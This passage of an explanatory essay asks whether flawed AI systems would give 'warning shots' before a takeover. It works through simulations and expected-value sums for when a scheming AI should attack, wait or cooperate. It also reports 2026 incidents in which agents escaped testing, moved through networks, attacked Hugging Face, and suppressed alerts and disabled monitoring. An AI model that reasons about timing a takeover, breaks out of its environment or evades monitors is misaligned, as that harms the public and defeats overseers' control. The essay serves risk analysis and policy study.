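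Real models may not follow this pattern, because their judgement may never catch up with their skill. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. But if a model's attacks were three times as likely to succeed, that would cancel out the improvement.

The false report about the ship didn't require a skilled AI. Harm of this kind depends on how often people use a system, how often it is wrong and how carefully they check its output. If a tool makes an error in 5% of reports and an office uses it for 100 reports, the office gets about five false ones. If a better tool makes an error in only 1% of reports, people may trust it with 10,000 reports and get about 100 false ones. They may also check each report less carefully because the tool is usually right.

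How much harm an answer can do then depends mostly on what people do with it, as in Wiener's examples. The false sentence about a ship's cargo would have been harmless in a student's essay, but it was dangerous because it reached people who could send armed forces to board the ship.

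## Whether imperfect AI would fail early and give warning

Even if flawed AI can be dangerous, its flaws might protect us by giving us early warning. An AI that overestimates its own abilities may try something harmful before it can succeed, and people who see it fail can prepare for the next attempt. Researchers call such a failure a "warning shot". A warning shot helps only if a dangerous AI acts too soon, people notice, and their response also protects them against more capable systems.

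### Why the worst planner would strike first

A sceptic of superintelligence used a simulation to illustrate the argument that imperfect AI would give early warning. In it, a thousand AIs secretly plan to take over the world, and each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance. They don't know this, and their own estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. Each AI attacks once its estimated preparation time has passed. The first attack typically comes after less than four years, because the most overconfident AI moves first. Most of the others estimated the time fairly well, but they now have to carry out their plans while people are looking for them.

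The first attack is premature unless every AI's estimate is at least ten years. If the estimates are independent, the chance of that with n AIs is

(1/2)ⁿ,

which is one in eight for three AIs and less than one in a thousand for ten.

The estimates might not be independent, since Amodei expects most AIs to derive from a handful of base models. If 90% of the variance came from an error that all thousand AIs share, the first attack would come about two years early on average, instead of about six and a half. An AI that close to being ready would do more damage and might win.

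The argument also weakens if takeovers start out extremely hard and quickly become easy. In one version of the simulation, developers released AIs over 50 years. The earliest needed a century to prepare a takeover, and the latest needed only a year. A late, accurate AI attacked before any of the early, overconfident ones. When the earliest AIs needed 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

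Warnings could come from crimes or accidents involving AI, as well as from power-seeking AI. Far more people want to rob banks than to take over the world, so criminals with AI will probably cause trouble before would-be dictators do. A well-meaning AI could also cause an accident by mislabeling a smallpox sample and sending it to the wrong laboratory.

### Acting on poor odds

An AI that judges its chances correctly might still attack early. Sotala thinks that the level of ability at which an AI stops cooperating could be anywhere from very low to very high, depending on its goals and its rivals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has a 5% chance of success if it acts now. If it waits, its chance will rise to 40%, but there is only a 10% chance that nobody will have replaced it or beaten it to power by then. Waiting therefore gives it a

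0.10 × 0.40 = 4%

chance of success, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. Waiting becomes the better choice once its chance of still being in place exceeds 12.5%.

A failed attack by one AI could change this calculation for others. Suppose another AI has a 20% chance of still being in place if it waits, which gives waiting an 8% chance of success. If people respond to the first attack with a crackdown that halves that 20% chance, waiting has only a 4% chance of success, and the AI would do better to attack immediately. Several more warnings could therefore follow the first in quick succession.

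These sums leave out the option of never attacking. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI with a limited chance of winning also has less motive to fight, because it could cooperate with people instead. Let complete success be worth 1 to the AI, failure 0, and cooperation c. If p is its chance of success, it should attack only if

p > c.

If cooperating is worth a tenth as much to an AI as a completely successful attack, an AI with a 5% chance of success will cooperate and one with a 40% chance will attack. Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it could get from a successful attack.

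This makes weak AIs safer but also less likely to give warning. If every AI reasoned this way, the first to attack would be one with good odds. The hopeful argument therefore holds only if there are weak AIs that also misjudge their chances. Poor judgement is at least easy to find in current models. Claude Mythos 5, for example, convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation.

### Patience, damage and denial

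In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reply that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They think any AI disaster that serves as a warning would almost certainly come from a much less capable system, and that people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics.

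Early failures could even help the patient AIs. If people shut down every AI that strikes too soon, the remaining ones will be better at waiting. A warning protects people from these AIs only if it leads to a search for hidden problems in systems that seem to behave well.

If AIs held back until they could win together, warning signs might not build steadily until the danger was obvious. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this to a revolution and imagines only scattered incidents beforehand, none of which makes the world stop using AI. His scenario depends on the AIs coordinating, though, and a thousand AIs of varying judgement might find it hard to stop the rash ones from acting too soon.

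A failed attempt can also be a disaster in its own right. Sotala's desperate AIs might kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone contained them. Smaller failures cost less but are less persuasive, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories*. They consider how accidents might lead to a ban on more powerful AI, and note that small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to cause a ban, while the reverse is true of huge ones. With invented numbers:

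| Size of accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leads to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Large | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Enormous | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

On these numbers, no size of accident offers much hope, because the likely ones don't persuade and the persuasive ones are unlikely.

Cappelen and colleagues add that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no small change to the system would have prevented it. People will always be tempted to blame human error or to think they can remove the faulty part. They can also disagree about whether a failure is a warning of a threat or just a bug.

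Even a shock that everyone notices may change little. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Even though it may have, research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. The two cases suggest that a shock has the most effect when people in power already have a plan they want to carry out.

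Competition could also weaken the effect of a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which a disaster would hurt both the leader and the follower. In a simplified version, the winner gains V, and a disaster with probability q costs each company D, whoever builds the AI. The winner expects V − qD and the loser −qD. The difference is V, so a company that learns D is larger than it thought has just as much reason to race as before.

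A warning could speed up the race if each company thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a company believes that the chance of disaster is 5% if it wins and 10% if its rival does. Its advantage from winning is then V + 0.05D, where V is the prize for winning and D is the harm it would suffer in a disaster. A warning that raises its estimate of D therefore gives it more reason to win. The paper concludes that a warning would be decisive only if it changed the payoffs, for example by making the company that causes a disaster liable for it. The model probably understates the effect of a warning, since governments can also ban the race, but it explains why frightened companies might not slow down by themselves.

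### What followed the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) called the agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The attack is a test of whether people notice when flawed AI fails and how they respond. It can't show whether an AI that wanted to take over would try before it could succeed, because the agents weren't attempting a takeover.

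OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to agents using the board to move through the network. They decided the test didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later.

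An early failure is of little use as a warning if nobody is watching for it. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. When it later ran the current version of the monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 commentary, lists several earlier warnings that drew little response. The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude led to a single congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages, but the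 details were deep in a 244-page document.

The commentary suggests that the Hugging Face attack got more attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. If so, the public's response to future failures will depend heavily on companies that have an incentive to play them down.

This time people did respond. Anthropic searched its own records and found its first three break-ins, so one company's failure exposed problems at another. In early August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its data.

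OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These substantial changes address the failure that let the attack go on for days.

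Early warnings also have limits. The pause delayed OpenAI's Astra model, but by November researchers were testing a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, didn't think the lesson was about AI. He pointed out that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept going after the warning signs. That is true, and Cappelen and colleagues predicted this reaction. There is also a reassuring technical explanation, because OpenAI's own tests found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.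 The attack was clearly the work of AI, but it was small and seemed fixable, so by Cappelen and colleagues' account we shouldn't expect it to lead to a ban.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered and misled the public. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, the public did not know about most of these early failures. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

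A successful lawsuit could change the payoffs in the way the race model requires. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more.

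Anthropic decided to delay its next main training run by at least six weeks, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. It is better evidence that a company can slow down voluntarily than that a warning made Anthropic do so.

Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None was law on 4 December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

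The events of 2026 therefore partly support the hopeful argument. Flawed systems failed before they could do catastrophic harm, and the failures led at least one company to watch its models much more closely. But OpenAI missed the first signs, and no new federal law yet requires any company to keep the protections it has added. Legislation often takes longer than four months, so it is too early to conclude that the warning has failed. Nobody died in the incidents, so they are also weak evidence of how governments would respond to one that killed people.
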